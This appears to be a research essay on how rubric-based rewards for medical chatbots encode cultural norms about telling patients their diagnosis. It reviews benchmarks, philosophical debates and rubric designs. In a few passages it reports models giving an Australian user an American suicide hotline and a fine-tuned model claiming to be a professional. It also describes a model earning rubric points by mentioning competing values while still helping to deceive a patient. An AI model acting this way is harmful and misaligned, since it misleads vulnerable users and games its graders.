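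Only three of the ten involve norms. One of those may result from a grader error, and another arose among HealthBench's own physicians rather than between countries. None concerns whether to tell a patient that she is dying, whether her relatives may be told first, or whether they may decide for her.

These studies therefore support the claim about ethical norms only indirectly. They show that physicians write local assumptions into criteria without noticing, and that a grader will apply those assumptions to users elsewhere. It is reasonable to expect the same of assumptions about families and dying patients, since a doctor who has always told the patient first may not think of it as a choice. But this is an inference from telephone numbers to ethics, and an important difference is that any local reader would recognize a wrong emergency number, whereas two local doctors may disagree about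 whether a criterion on disclosure is wrong at all.

The examples also can't show how common normative mismatches are. The researchers chose them because they were clear, and HealthBench seems to have few conversations about disclosing a diagnosis.

### Do models follow the norms that patients reveal?

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots notice how each user's family handles illness, which could help them avoid applying one norm to everyone. It uses 60 simulated patients based on health profiles of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese). Each patient accepts or rejects each of her culture's values at random, so two Chinese patients can want opposite things. A patient follows a norm if she accepts more of the values behind it than she rejects, and avoids it if she rejects more. One norm for the Chinese patients is to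 involve relatives in medical decisions and perhaps let a senior relative have the final say.

Each patient has 18 earlier conversations with a chatbot in which she reveals these preferences without naming her background. For example, she may mention that she always checks with her elders. The model being tested then answers 52 questions from real health forums. GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist, in effect a small rubric, of how the answers should adapt to each patient, and also did the grading.

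The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 as the model under test.

| What the model knew about the patient | Adapted to norms she follows | Adapted to norms she avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Her earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Her earlier conversations, plus an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| A full list of the norms she follows and avoids | 22.2% | 50.9% |

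Most of GPT-5.2's success in the last column, which the researchers describe as resistance to stereotypes, is luck. The model scored 47.3% there with no information about the patient, and adding the patient's earlier conversations raised the score by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.0 in the other column. It mostly gave its usual answer, which happened to suit patients who reject their culture's norms. For example, an answer that never mentions relatives will suit a patient who wants to decide alone, even if it wasn't based on her preference.

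The 6.5% probably understates the model's ability. The checklist could fail a good answer about a rash for not mentioning the patient's elders, even if there was no reason to mention them. The grading was also rough. On 50 answers that two people checked, GPT-5.2's verdicts agreed with one of them 64% of the time and with the other 62%, while the two people agreed with each other 74% of the time. GPT-5.2 is also no longer current, and newer models may adapt better. Still, these errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 6.5% versus 51.7%. Even with the full list, none of the five models did well on the norms patients follow. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 26.7%.

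If the son had mentioned in earlier chats that his mother always leaves medical matters to his father, that would be useful evidence about what she wants, but these results suggest that a chatbot might ignore it. However, the averages combine family decisions with diet, modesty and traditional medicine, so they don't show how models treat family norms in particular. The study also measured what models do after all their training, and didn't look at rubric training specifically.

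### Firm answers where doctors divide

The 12 models in Chandak and colleagues' study gave steady answers even to dilemmas that split a panel of American physicians. The researchers also estimated how much weight each decision-maker gave to each of the four principles.

In one dilemma, the choice is between holding a psychiatric patient against his will and discharging him. The hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. For each principle, the researchers scored an option +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither, and subtracted the second option's score from the first's. They called the difference Δ and fitted this equation to each decision-maker's choices:

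log-odds of choosing the first option = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

Each w is the weight of one principle. Someone who usually chooses the option that respects the patient's wishes, whatever else is at stake, will have a large weight for autonomy. The researchers then converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but between 6.1% and 12.8% for four of the models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro). The other eight models were no further from the group's overall profile than most individual physicians were. At least four models therefore seem to give autonomy much less weight than American doctors do, which counts against the view that models have absorbed American medicine's emphasis on autonomy and now spread it abroad.

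The shares are uncertain because people disagree about which principles an option promotes. When other physicians rescored the options, the top principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The comparison with the panel was more stable, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians. The dilemmas were in English and all the physicians worked in the United States, so the study can't show whether a Japanese or Indian panel would have been closer to the models.

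The models' explanations were more balanced than their decisions. On average, the models mentioned 86% of the principles that favored one option or the other, but they nearly always chose the same option. A rubric criterion such as "acknowledges the competing values" would therefore give points to most of these answers without affecting what they recommend. A model could earn the points by telling the son that his mother's wishes and the family's love both matter, and still help him hide the diagnosis every time he asked.

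Each dilemma also stated what the patient or the patient's representative wanted, so the study doesn't show whether a model would ask the son what his mother wants when he hasn't said.

### Individualist advice and how to measure it

A study of everyday dilemmas seems to contradict the finding about autonomy. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten problems, such as an arranged marriage or a job abroad that would mean leaving aging parents. The questions came in seven languages, with or without a sentence naming one of ten countries. Two other models rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata subtracted a score for the country's own values, taken from the World Values Survey, from the ratings.

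On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey score. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85, and was 0.82 for India. For Japan it was −0.43, so the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than the survey suggests they are. The study attributes this to old stereotypes in the training data. If so, a chatbot that adapts to a country may be adapting to what people used to write about it. Papers similarly kept repeating old figures on how rarely Japanese doctors tell patients they have cancer.

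The two studies can both be right, because Chandak and colleagues asked models to act as a physician choosing for a patient, while Jeripity Venkata had users ask about their own lives. Models may favor the wishes of whoever is presented as the decision-maker, as *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* also found. The son's case falls between the two because he asks about someone else's life but presents himself as the person who decides.

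The size of the gaps is doubtful, however. The answers for India averaged about 3.0, which the rating scale defines as balanced, and India's gap exists because its survey scores average about 2.2. One of those scores, for whether women should work after marriage, is 2.08 in the main text and 1.00 in the appendix. The paper gives 1.00 as the lowest possible country average, so that score would mean everyone surveyed in India gave the same extreme answer. An error in the rescaling is more likely. The ratings also came from models that may share the bias they were used to detect, and the two raters agreed only moderately.

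Only two of the ten dilemmas are medical. In one, a family objects to a relative seeing a therapist, and in the other, a family thinks a patient should not question a doctor. The advice leaned toward the individual in both. But the study compared the therapy answers with how religious each country is, which is a poor guide to what people there think of therapy. No dilemma involves hiding a diagnosis. The study suggests human feedback from individualist countries and English-language text as possible causes of the bias, but it didn't test either.

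### Australian ethics and American hotlines

A model may also apply one country's rules after the user has named another. For *PsychEthicsBench*, Shen, Fong and colleagues (2026) drew 392 ethical principles from Australian codes and policies for psychologists and psychiatrists, and used models to turn them into test questions. They chose Australia partly because its rules differ from America's despite the shared language. Many American states allow doctors to commit a patient mainly because the patient is a danger to themselves or others. Australian law also considers whether treatment is necessary and whether the patient can decide.

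The test has 2,612 open-ended questions, some from patients, some from professionals and some from third parties such as parents. The researchers told 14 models to answer in the context of Australia. Nearly all of them still referred to American institutions, and one answer gave the telephone number of an American suicide hotline, which is dangerous for an Australian in crisis. These results suggest that naming the country in a question doesn't reliably override a model's learned default.

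The study also compared models with versions that other developers had trained further for mental health. The table shows how often each model's open-ended answers passed a basic quality check and broke none of the ethical rules.

| Original model | Ethical answers | Mental-health version | Ethical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | Crispers-7B | 65.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 59.9% | SQPsychLLM-8B | 9.7% |
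| Llama2-13B | 48.9% | MentaLLaMA-13B | 60.8% |
| Llama2-13B | 48.9% | EmoLLaMA-13B | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.8% | Crispers-14B | 64.9% |

Four of the five specialized versions did worse on ethics than the models they came from, though presumably nobody intended this. SQPsychLLM-8B, which was trained on therapist-client dialogues, often claimed to be a professional. Some of the decline was a general loss of quality, since fewer than half of that model's answers passed the quality check.

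These results make it more plausible that training on one set of medical questions can change how a model behaves on others. They don't show that training with rubrics has this effect, because the developers used other kinds of training. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged the answers.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains matched models on rubrics from different medical cultures and compares what they advise about disclosure. The rubric studies graded finished models without retraining them. The model studies found values and habits but couldn't trace them to a rubric, because the models had also learned from vast amounts of text and other feedback. To isolate a rubric's effect, an experiment would have to change only the rubric.

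Researchers could start with several copies of one model and a few hundred conversations about serious illness, mixed with ordinary medical questions. The copies would share the same factual and institutional criteria and differ only in the criteria about who should know and who should decide.

| Copy | Who writes the criteria on disclosure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | Shows what the model advises after the same medical training |
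| 2 | A panel of American physicians | Tests the effect of American norms |
| 3 | A second American panel | Shows how much two panels from one country differ |
| 4 | A panel of South Korean physicians | Tests the effect of Korean norms |

South Korea is a good choice because palliative care doctors there were less likely than those in Japan or Taiwan to tell the patient before the family. The researchers need the second American panel because they could otherwise mistake ordinary disagreement between any two groups of doctors for a difference between countries. The panels should write about the same number of criteria, worth the same total points, and one grader should score all the answers. The researchers should also train each copy several times, since results vary by chance between runs.

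Before training, researchers would need to check that the model sometimes gives each kind of advice. Otherwise one panel's criteria might have nothing to reward, and the experiment would seem to show that norms don't transfer.

The test would use new cases and change one detail at a time. The user could be the son, his mother or her doctor. The family could live in Seoul, Chicago or an unspecified place. The mother could have said she wants to know the diagnosis, said she doesn't, or said nothing. Doctors from both countries, unaware of which model wrote each answer, would record whether it advised telling her, asking her first, telling relatives first or hiding the diagnosis. Human readers are important because an AI grader that had helped to train the models might share their biases.

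With 200 test cases and one answer to each, a difference between two copies would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The researchers would need more cases to detect a smaller effect. Asking each question ten times would not help much, because models tend to give similar answers each time.

All of this is feasible. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations. For JHealthBench-L, Hisada and colleagues budgeted one hour of physicians' time per case, costing about 11,000 yen. At that rate, 300 cases for each of three panels would take 900 hours and cost about 10 million yen, though writing new criteria may take longer than adapting old ones.

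JHealthBench-L also shows that comparing related models can reveal the effects of training data. A version of Qwen3-8B with further training on Japanese text met 17.4 percentage points more of the Japan-specific criteria than the original. In a different pair of models, further training on Japanese medical material made almost no difference on those criteria. Training on a country's material can therefore make a model's answers fit that country better, but it does not always do so.

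The most informative messages would mention neither where the family lives nor what the mother wants. If the American and Korean copies differed on these messages clearly more than the two American copies did, the rubrics would have changed the model's default advice. If they still differed when the message said that the mother had asked for the truth, at least one of them would have learned to put its panel's norm ahead of her request.

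## Should the criteria be universal or local?

Training copies of a model on American and Korean rubrics could show that the rubrics change its advice, but not which copy should answer the son. A developer that found a difference would still have to decide whether to use the same disclosure criteria everywhere or vary them by place. Philosophers call this the dispute between universalism and relativism. People often confuse three separate claims in it.

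- Practices differ. Doctors in Shandong often conceal a cancer diagnosis, and doctors in Chicago rarely do.
- Each practice is right where people accept it. Concealment is right in Shandong and wrong in Chicago, and neither city is making a mistake.
- One principle requires different acts in different circumstances. If doctors everywhere should respect a patient's wishes, they should tell patients who want to know and spare those who don't.

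The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes descriptive relativism, the claim that moral views differ deeply between societies, from metaethical relativism, the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a group's standards. Universalism holds that some moral standards apply to everyone, which is compatible with one principle requiring different acts in different circumstances.

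### Why difference doesn't establish relativism

American doctors generally hid cancer diagnoses from patients in 1961 but generally disclosed them by 1977. Most patients in a 1950 study already wanted to know, so it is at least as plausible that the earlier doctors were wrong about what they owed their patients as that each practice was right while it was accepted. If acceptance made a practice right, the change would not have corrected an error.

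Defenders of relativism therefore usually add the premise that reason can't settle the deepest moral disagreements. This is only partly convincing for disclosure, because some of the dispute is about whether the truth destroys hope and what patients want, and researchers can study both. Kopelman (2000) argues in *Multiculturalism and truthfulness* that people from different cultures can often resolve their disagreements with shared methods of moral reasoning. But evidence wouldn't move someone who believes, as Fan does, that the family is the proper decision-maker, so part of the dispute may well remain.

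The philosopher J. David Velleman offers an argument that doesn't depend on disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that communities divide up actions differently and that reasons for acting depend on a community's perspective. An American doctor might describe the son's plan as lying to a patient, while the son describes it as carrying a burden for his mother. Velleman's view plausibly explains how the two could misunderstand each other. But when the mother asks what the scan showed, both know that "nothing serious" is false, so they share more than the argument assumes.

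Even if relativism were true, it wouldn't imply that a model should give each country its own norm. In the more common version, people judge others by the standards of their own group, so an American physician could penalize concealment in Seoul without being mistaken. Only the less common version applies the standards of the people being judged. The encyclopedia also reports that most philosophers reject the popular idea that relativism implies tolerance.

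### One principle, different acts

A criterion can be universal and still reward different answers. Telling someone with chest pain to call the local ambulance service is good advice everywhere, although the number differs between countries. Respect for autonomy can work the same way. According to *Cultural Differences in Patients' Preferences for Paternalism*, Beauchamp and Childress, who developed the four principles, accept that a patient may choose a paternalistic doctor. If a patient tells her doctors to deal with her son, respect for autonomy, which usually requires them to inform her, supports talking to him instead. LaFollette (1991), in *The Truth in Ethical Relativism*, similarly thinks relativists are right that ethics is relative in some respects but draw the wrong conclusion from this.

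Samprón, Balak and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical universality in medicine*, apply this idea to a case much like the son's. A 25-year-old immigrant is losing her sight because of a brain tumor. A male relative who speaks the doctor's language insists on hearing everything himself and refuses surgery for her. The doctor uses a translation device so that she can hear the information and ask questions. Once she understands her situation, she chooses to let the relative speak for her, and the doctor accepts this. Samprón and colleagues distinguish between universal principles, the rules that interpret them, and clinical practice, and say that culture should mainly affect how doctors carry out their obligations.

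The case avoids a difficulty because the patient learns the facts before she hands over the conversation. The son's mother might prefer never to learn them. A doctor who informed her first would override that wish, so offering her the truth, which she could decline, fits her case better.

One can distinguish this kind of universalism from relativism by keeping the mother's wishes and situation the same and changing only what other people in her society approve of. If the right answer changes, the standard is relative. A universalist can still treat custom as relevant when it changes what an act does. For instance, if a hospital asks only dying patients how much they want to know, a patient who is asked can infer that she is dying, so the doctor may need to raise the subject differently.

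Samprón and colleagues argue that universal obligations follow from the equal moral worth of all patients. Equal worth is a good reason not to give a Korean woman less protection than an American one, but it doesn't determine what the protection should be. A doctor who told every patient's family first would also be treating patients equally. Their historical argument better supports autonomy. Consent rules such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed abuses by doctors, so there is reason to see them as corrections of errors and not just as one culture's taste.

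### Macklin and the common morality

The American philosopher Ruth Macklin defended universal standards in *Against Relativism*, a 1999 book on cultural diversity in medicine. Laurie and Grodin's (2000) review, which has the same title, begins with female genital cutting, which up to 99% of women in some African countries had undergone. If acceptance made a practice right, anyone, including a girl in one of those countries, would find it hard to say that this one was wrong.

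In *Ethical Relativism in a Multicultural Society*, Macklin asks which values are culturally relative and which rest on a universal principle, and warns that too much tolerance can harm patients. She argues that without general principles there is no systematic way to justify a judgment about a cultural practice, and no moral progress, by which she means laws becoming more humane and showing more respect for every person. She doesn't think every custom has to change. Opening a conversation about cancer with "Allah's will" would probably count as culturally relative, but lying to a patient who asks for her diagnosis probably would not.

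Laurie and Grodin sympathize with this position but regret that Macklin assumes her universals are valuable without defending that claim. She considers it futile to argue with people who deny that such universals exist. A developer can't dismiss those people so easily, because some of the physicians it hires may share their view. Macklin finds respect for persons in most of the cultures she discusses, but a family that hides a diagnosis from a patient out of love could claim to be showing that respect.

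Beauchamp and Childress trace universal standards to a common morality, which they define as the "set of universal norms shared by all persons committed to morality" (quoted in Annoni, 2025, *Toward a Global Bioethics*). Religions, professions and cultures add their own ideals and duties, which they call particular moralities. A norm such as "do no harm" is too general to guide a doctor, so people have to specify it by spelling out who must do what, when and how. They may specify it differently, as long as the result doesn't conflict with the common morality.

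Beauchamp and Childress consider truthfulness a common norm, but other considerations can outweigh it, as they can the four principles. Rubric A, which rewards saying that the mother is entitled to know, and Rubric B, which rewards telling relatives first, could therefore both be acceptable specifications. The concealing message, which Rubric B fails to penalize, would be much harder to justify.

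Annoni argues that the approach can't be both useful in practice and acceptable worldwide. A less specific principle is acceptable to more people but gives doctors less guidance. Beauchamp and Childress's book is nearly 500 pages long and reflects 40 years of work on clinical cases, so in Annoni's view it is already too specific for everyone to share. This trade-off is particularly awkward for rubrics. Almost everyone could accept the criterion "shows respect for the patient", but graders would have to guess what it required. They could reliably check "says that the mother is entitled to know", but physicians disagree on that point.

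Critics also doubt that all societies share the common morality. Annoni cites the bioethicist Søren Holm's view that it came from only part of American morality, so it may not transfer to other societies. *Principlism, medical individualism, and health promotion in resource-poor countries* adds that Confucian and African traditions see a person as essentially related to others, while Jewish tradition puts the value of life before autonomy. Beauchamp and Childress can answer that they don't rank the principles, so other traditions may weigh them differently. That is a good reply to the charge of American bias, but unranked principles lack much of the guidance a rubric writer would want.

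The phrase "committed to morality" creates another difficulty. A defender can say that anyone who rejects a norm isn't committed, and then no disagreement would count against the theory. Samprón and colleagues object that even real agreement wouldn't prove a norm correct, since most people in a society can be wrong. Their objection applies equally to local rubrics, because a criterion would still need a reason behind it even if every physician in Shandong accepted it.

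### Engelhardt on moral strangers

H. Tristram Engelhardt Jr., an American physician and philosopher, thought the search for universal moral content was hopeless. In *The Foundations of Bioethics*, first published in 1986, he pointed out that people rank liberty, equality, security and prosperity differently. Proving that one ranking is best requires a standard for comparing them, but choosing that standard already involves deciding what matters most. The argument therefore either assumes its conclusion or needs a further standard, and so on without end.

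Engelhardt called people who don't share basic moral premises moral strangers. He concluded that secular argument can't give them a common morality with any real content. If they still want to settle disputes without force, the only authority left is the permission of the people involved. Engelhardt became an Orthodox Christian and believed there was a true morality, so he wasn't claiming that each culture's practice is right, only that secular reason can't establish the true morality for moral strangers.

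He also had an explanation for why the four principles often seem to work. People who already share a moral outlook can use them to reach agreement even when their theories differ, but moral strangers will interpret the same words differently. The Japanese and American rules on disclosure fit this explanation, since both can be justified by beneficence and autonomy yet require different things of the mother's doctors.

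Universalists can reply that Engelhardt exaggerates how much people disagree. The son and an American doctor both want to spare his mother pain, and both think that lying needs a justification, which is why the son gives one. Doctors' organizations have also reached agreements that would be surprising if Engelhardt's theory were right. According to Annoni, the World Medical Association spent four years revising its International Code of Medical Ethics and adopted it unanimously in 2022, with a new part on individual consent and the patient's autonomy. A follower of Engelhardt could answer that the delegates agreed on the wording without settling the hard cases. Annoni also criticizes the code for being vague and for having no procedure for resolving conflicts between its principles.

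The principle of permission may also have more moral content than Engelhardt admitted. He presented it as a condition for peaceful cooperation that doesn't depend on valuing freedom above other things. But applying it requires deciding whose permission counts. A family that regards itself as the decision-maker will not see why each member must consent separately, so his rule favors one side of a dispute in which he meant it to be neutral.

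It also helps the son less than he might expect, because his mother hasn't given anyone permission to deceive her. He could argue that she gave it tacitly by living all her life in a family that shares such decisions, but her doctors would need some evidence that this is true of her.

*Autonomy in Japan* (2022) concludes that universalism and relativism remain deadlocked. Other bioethicists instead look for rules that would let people with different worldviews work together. *Religion Welcome Here* proposes five constraints: civility, change from within, justice, non-domination and tolerance. According to *Justice Before Pluriversality*, a reply to the proposal, its defenders deny that it is relativism, because they still allow criticism of worldviews that harm people or destroy other worldviews. The proposal gives a useful warning about American companies imposing their norms on Korean families.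 But non-domination should also protect a mother from her son, and the five constraints give no way to decide which danger is greater here.

### China's own tradition of telling patients

Arguments for local criteria often rely on descriptions of the local culture that may be wrong. The bioethicist Jing-Bao Nie, a coauthor of the interview study in Beijing and Tianjin, makes this case about China. In *The “Cultural Differences” Argument and Its Misconceptions*, Nie distinguishes the descriptive claim that concealment is the authentic Chinese norm from the normative claim that doctors should therefore keep concealing, and rejects both.

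As a medical student and intern in China in the 1980s, Nie learned to write the English abbreviation "Ca" on a patient's card instead of the Chinese character for cancer. In *The Fallacy and Danger of Dichotomizing Cultural Differences*, Nie (2012) cites biographies of physicians from many dynasties as evidence of an older Chinese tradition, going back at least 26 centuries, of telling patients directly that they would die. Western medicine favored concealment until the 1960s or later, and Nie suggests that modern Chinese concealment may owe something to that norm. If so, a Chinese rubric that rewarded concealment could be preserving a norm that came partly from the West.

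This history is strong evidence that telling patients the truth is not foreign to China. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary doctors did, because biographers choose famous physicians and can show their skill by describing deaths they correctly predicted. Nie also recognizes that a custom's age does not make it right. The separate ethical argument is that truthfulness is a central Confucian virtue and that doctors should not impose on others what they wouldn't want themselves. Most Chinese health workers who answered surveys wanted to know their own diagnosis.

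Confucian truthfulness has exceptions, though. In a story that Nie quotes from the *Analects*, Confucius approves of a father and son who conceal each other's misconduct. Nie would allow doctors to withhold the truth in rare cases, such as a confirmed risk of suicide, and would not force it on patients who prefer not to know. Fan and Li read the tradition very differently, writing in 2004 that Chinese medical ethics "remains committed to hiding the truth as well as to lying when necessary". Whoever is right about Confucius, the claim that "Chinese culture requires concealment" leaves out a large part of a debate within Chinese ethics.

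### Who speaks for a culture?

Patients and relatives may disagree as sharply as scholars do. Nie reports a 2009 survey at a Beijing hospital clinic that asked both groups whom the doctor should tell about a cancer diagnosis.

| Whom the doctor should tell | 175 patients | 238 relatives |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | 42.0% | 2.1% |
| The patient and the family together | 31.4% | 16.4% |
| Only the family | 26.3% | More than 75% |

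Among the patients, 73% wanted the doctor to inform them, alone or with their family, but only about 18% of the relatives agreed. Across all 413 people the figure is about 42%, but that depends on the researchers having recruited more relatives than patients. A developer who wanted "the Chinese view" could get a large majority for either side, or a fairly even split, by choosing whom to count.

Surveys of the same kind of person also produce different results. In Shenyang, 83% of the relatives of elderly cancer patients considered it essential to tell the truth about a terminal illness. Differences in wording and hospitals may explain much of the contrast with Beijing, so one survey can establish little about a country. When a survey of 311 cancer patients in Guangzhou offered a third option, 73% said that patients should be fully informed, 3% said they should not be told, and 24% said it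 should depend on what the patient wants.

One person's view may change with the role they answer in. In a 2004 survey that Nie describes, 180 nurses in Shandong answered much like the doctors there. Of the nurses, 93% would want to know about their own serious illness, but 72% would withhold the truth from patients. When they answered as relatives, 69% would tell the patient after a delay and 28% would never tell.

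Agreement among physicians wouldn't settle the question either. Annoni draws on the philosopher Robert Veatch, who argued in 1979 that a profession can set rules for how its members treat one another, but that rules for treating patients need patients' agreement too. The World Medical Association consulted the public about its 2022 code, but only its members decided what went in. Annoni compares this with rich countries inviting comments from poor ones and then voting alone.

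Physician-written rubrics have the same weakness, and choosing local physicians doesn't remove it, since they may not share their patients' wishes. Nie advises treating each patient individually, with input from the family, which allows for cultural differences without requiring anyone to represent a whole culture.

### What UNESCO's declaration allows

Governments have also tried to say how much weight culture should carry. In October 2005, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights by acclamation (UN News Centre, *UNESCO adopts Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights*, 2005). The declaration is not a binding treaty, and the agency said states could still write laws that suited their own cultures and traditions.

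According to *The Ethical Assessment of the Stay-At-Home Order in South Africa*, Article 5 calls for respect for people's autonomy to make decisions, as long as they take responsibility for those decisions and respect the autonomy of others. The requirement to respect others' autonomy matters when the user is a relative. The son can claim autonomy over his own life, but Article 5 gives him no authority over what his mother may learn about hers.

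Samprón and colleagues point to two limits on appeals to culture. They read Article 6.3 as saying that collective authority can't replace an individual's autonomy. The article covers research on communities, where a leader's agreement may not replace a participant's consent, so applying it to a son and his mother extends it beyond that setting. Under Article 12, which is more general, cultural diversity should be given due regard, but no one may use it to justify infringing human dignity, human rights or the declaration's principles. UNESCO's 2001 declaration on cultural diversity had already barred people from invoking diversity to infringe human rights.

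On this reading, "it is our custom" can explain why a family wants secrecy but can't justify secrecy that violates the mother's rights. Whether secrecy does violate them is harder to say. The declaration states its principles in general terms, and *The interplay of ethics and genetic technologies in balancing the social valuation* reports the legal scholar Andorno's explanation that nations define autonomy, justice and solidarity differently. If people disagree about what autonomy means, a limit that protects autonomy won't end the disagreement. The limit does rule out the simplest relativist argument, that local acceptance is enough.

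### What 348 professionals preferred

Professionals who might build or use medical chatbots are divided too. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 people in medicine, language technology and anthropology in Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants chose between two positions. The first was that answers to medical questions should rest only on current scientific knowledge, regardless of the language of the question. The second was that language is part of cultural identity, so answers should refer to medical practices in that language's culture.

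| Group | People | Preferred consistent answers across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Germany | 60 | 65% |
| Medicine, Spain | 57 | 53% |
| Medicine, United States | 53 | 43% |
| Language technology, average of the three countries | 121 | 61% |
| Anthropology, average of the three countries | 57 | 19% |

Anthropologists clearly favored adaptation in all three countries. Among the medical and language-technology groups, only the German medical group had a statistically significant preference. German medical respondents also favored giving everyone the same answer significantly more than American ones did. This is evidence against the idea that American medical professionals are especially keen on uniform answers, although respondents were choosing a general policy, not a norm about disclosure.

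The survey asked about language, which is a poor guide to location. Bui and colleagues note that a question in Spanish may come from Madrid, rural Oaxaca or Buenos Aires. The son could write in English from Chicago, London or Mumbai. In eight of the 44 relevant comments, participants wrote that language is not culture. The most common theme, in 13 comments, was that the medical content should stay the same while how it is communicated may adapt.

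Neither statement fits the son's request well. Science can't determine who should hear a diagnosis, so someone could want the same drug doses in every language and still want local norms on disclosure. Even on medical questions, science doesn't always produce a single guideline. Bui and colleagues point out that American doctors use a risk calculator for osteoporosis with about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use one with more than 50, though both calculators draw on much the same research.

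The 170 medical professionals surveyed included 18 whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma, and some participants had not yet graduated. The survey included no Asian or African country, so it provides no direct evidence about medical professionals there. Bui and colleagues expect a wider sample to favor adaptation more, which is plausible but untested. They found no study comparing how patients fare with consistent answers and with adapted ones.

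A developer can't fill these gaps by asking models to answer as experts. When Bui and colleagues asked 11 open models the same question, models in the role of a medical professional chose consistency 84% of the time, while only 54% of human medical respondents did. The models also failed to reproduce the difference between countries, so a developer who relied on them would overestimate how much experts agree.

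### The son's request under each position

A universal criterion for the son's message could require that doctors always tell the mother, or that they find out how much she wants to know. The first requirement would be wrong for her if she doesn't want to know. Under the second, what she is told depends on her wishes, and her doctors can still follow local practice on who breaks the news, how slowly, and which relatives are in the room.

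A relativist would first have to know which society's norm applies, and the son hasn't said where he lives. Suppose the family moved from Seoul to Los Angeles ten years ago. Doctors in Seoul might tell him first, but an American hospital would normally need his mother's permission to tell him anything. In the Los Angeles survey, Korean Americans of about her age were almost evenly divided on whether a doctor should tell a patient about cancer. A more precise answer would require smaller groups, such as Korean American women in their seventies who go to her church. Only a group made up of her alone would fit her exactly, and learning its norm would mean asking her.

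Like Freedman's offer of the truth, the rule about finding out what a patient wants isn't neutral, and some patients would rather not be asked. An indirect question, such as whether the patient usually handles medical news herself, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The rule is still easier to defend than one that lets relatives decide for her, because it can accommodate patients who want their families in charge as well as those who don't.

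The two positions conflict most clearly if the mother has already said, "If it's cancer, I want to know," and everyone else in her family and her hospital thinks she shouldn't be told. A relativist who takes local acceptance as the standard would let the son keep the diagnosis from her. A universalist who gives weight to her wishes would not help him hide it. A developer has to choose between them, and the case for following her wishes is stronger, because the relativist has to explain why the views of everyone around her count as her culture when her own view doesn't.

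## Ways to write rewards for more than one medical culture

Whether a developer decides to follow the mother's wishes or local practice, it has to turn that decision into criteria a grader can check. It can choose from four designs.

- A shared rubric applies the same criteria to every conversation, wherever the user lives.
- National rubrics give each country its own criteria, from its own physicians.
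- Local conditions keep one set of criteria, but let what counts as meeting them depend on the law, services and customs of the place.
- Criteria about the patient's wishes reward an answer for finding out what this patient wants.

### One criterion in four designs

Rubric A gives 6 points for saying that the mother is entitled to know her diagnosis. The table shows that criterion rewritten for each design, along with the advantage each sample answer would receive if it were the only criterion. Answer 1 asserts the mother's right and denies the relatives any say. Answer 2 also affirms her right, but advises asking her how much she wants to hear. Answer 3 goes through the relatives and drafts the message that conceals her diagnosis.

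| Design | Criterion | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rubric | Says that the mother is entitled to know her diagnosis | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| National rubric, United States | The same | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| National rubric, South Korea | Advises having the relatives hear the news first | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |
| Local conditions | Fits the law and usual practice where the mother lives, and asks where that is if the son hasn't said | 0 | 0 | 0 |
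| Patient's wishes | Advises finding out how much the mother wants to know | −0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |

The Korean criterion is invented, and real Korean physicians might not write it.

A shared rubric is the cheapest design because it needs only one panel and no information about the user. Outsiders can also inspect it easily. But if the panel's norm is wrong for some patients, the model still learns to apply it to them. The rubric also can't distinguish Answer 1's bluntness from Answer 2's tact.

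National rubrics need a panel for each country. At the rate budgeted for JHealthBench-L, the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, adapting all 5,000 conversations would take about 5,000 physician-hours and cost about 55 million yen per country. The developer also has to match each conversation to a country, and the son doesn't name one. If training scored responses to his message equally often under the American and Korean rubrics, the advantages in the table would cancel out and the model would learn nothing from them. If he mentioned Seoul, the model could learn to switch to Korean norms, but it would then give every family in Seoul the same advice, whatever the mother wanted.

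Dey and colleagues propose a version of the local-conditions design. They would keep HealthBench as the base and add checks that account for the region, carry a date, and test for a property instead of a fixed answer. A check for "gives the local emergency number" would credit 119 in Japan without changes to the rest of the rubric. This works well for facts that someone can look up, such as whether a hospital needs the patient's permission before it talks to relatives, but less well for "usual practice", which doctors, relatives and patients may all describe differently. In the table, the criterion has no effect because none of the three answers asks where the family lives, so the developer might first have to show the model examples of answers that do.

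A criterion about the patient's wishes rewards Freedman's offer of the truth. On its own, it favors only Answer 2 and discourages Answers 1 and 3 equally. Adding an 8-point deduction for drafting a message that deceives the mother would change the three answers' advantages to 0.12, 1.16 and −1.28, so training would strongly discourage only Answer 3, which helps with the lie.

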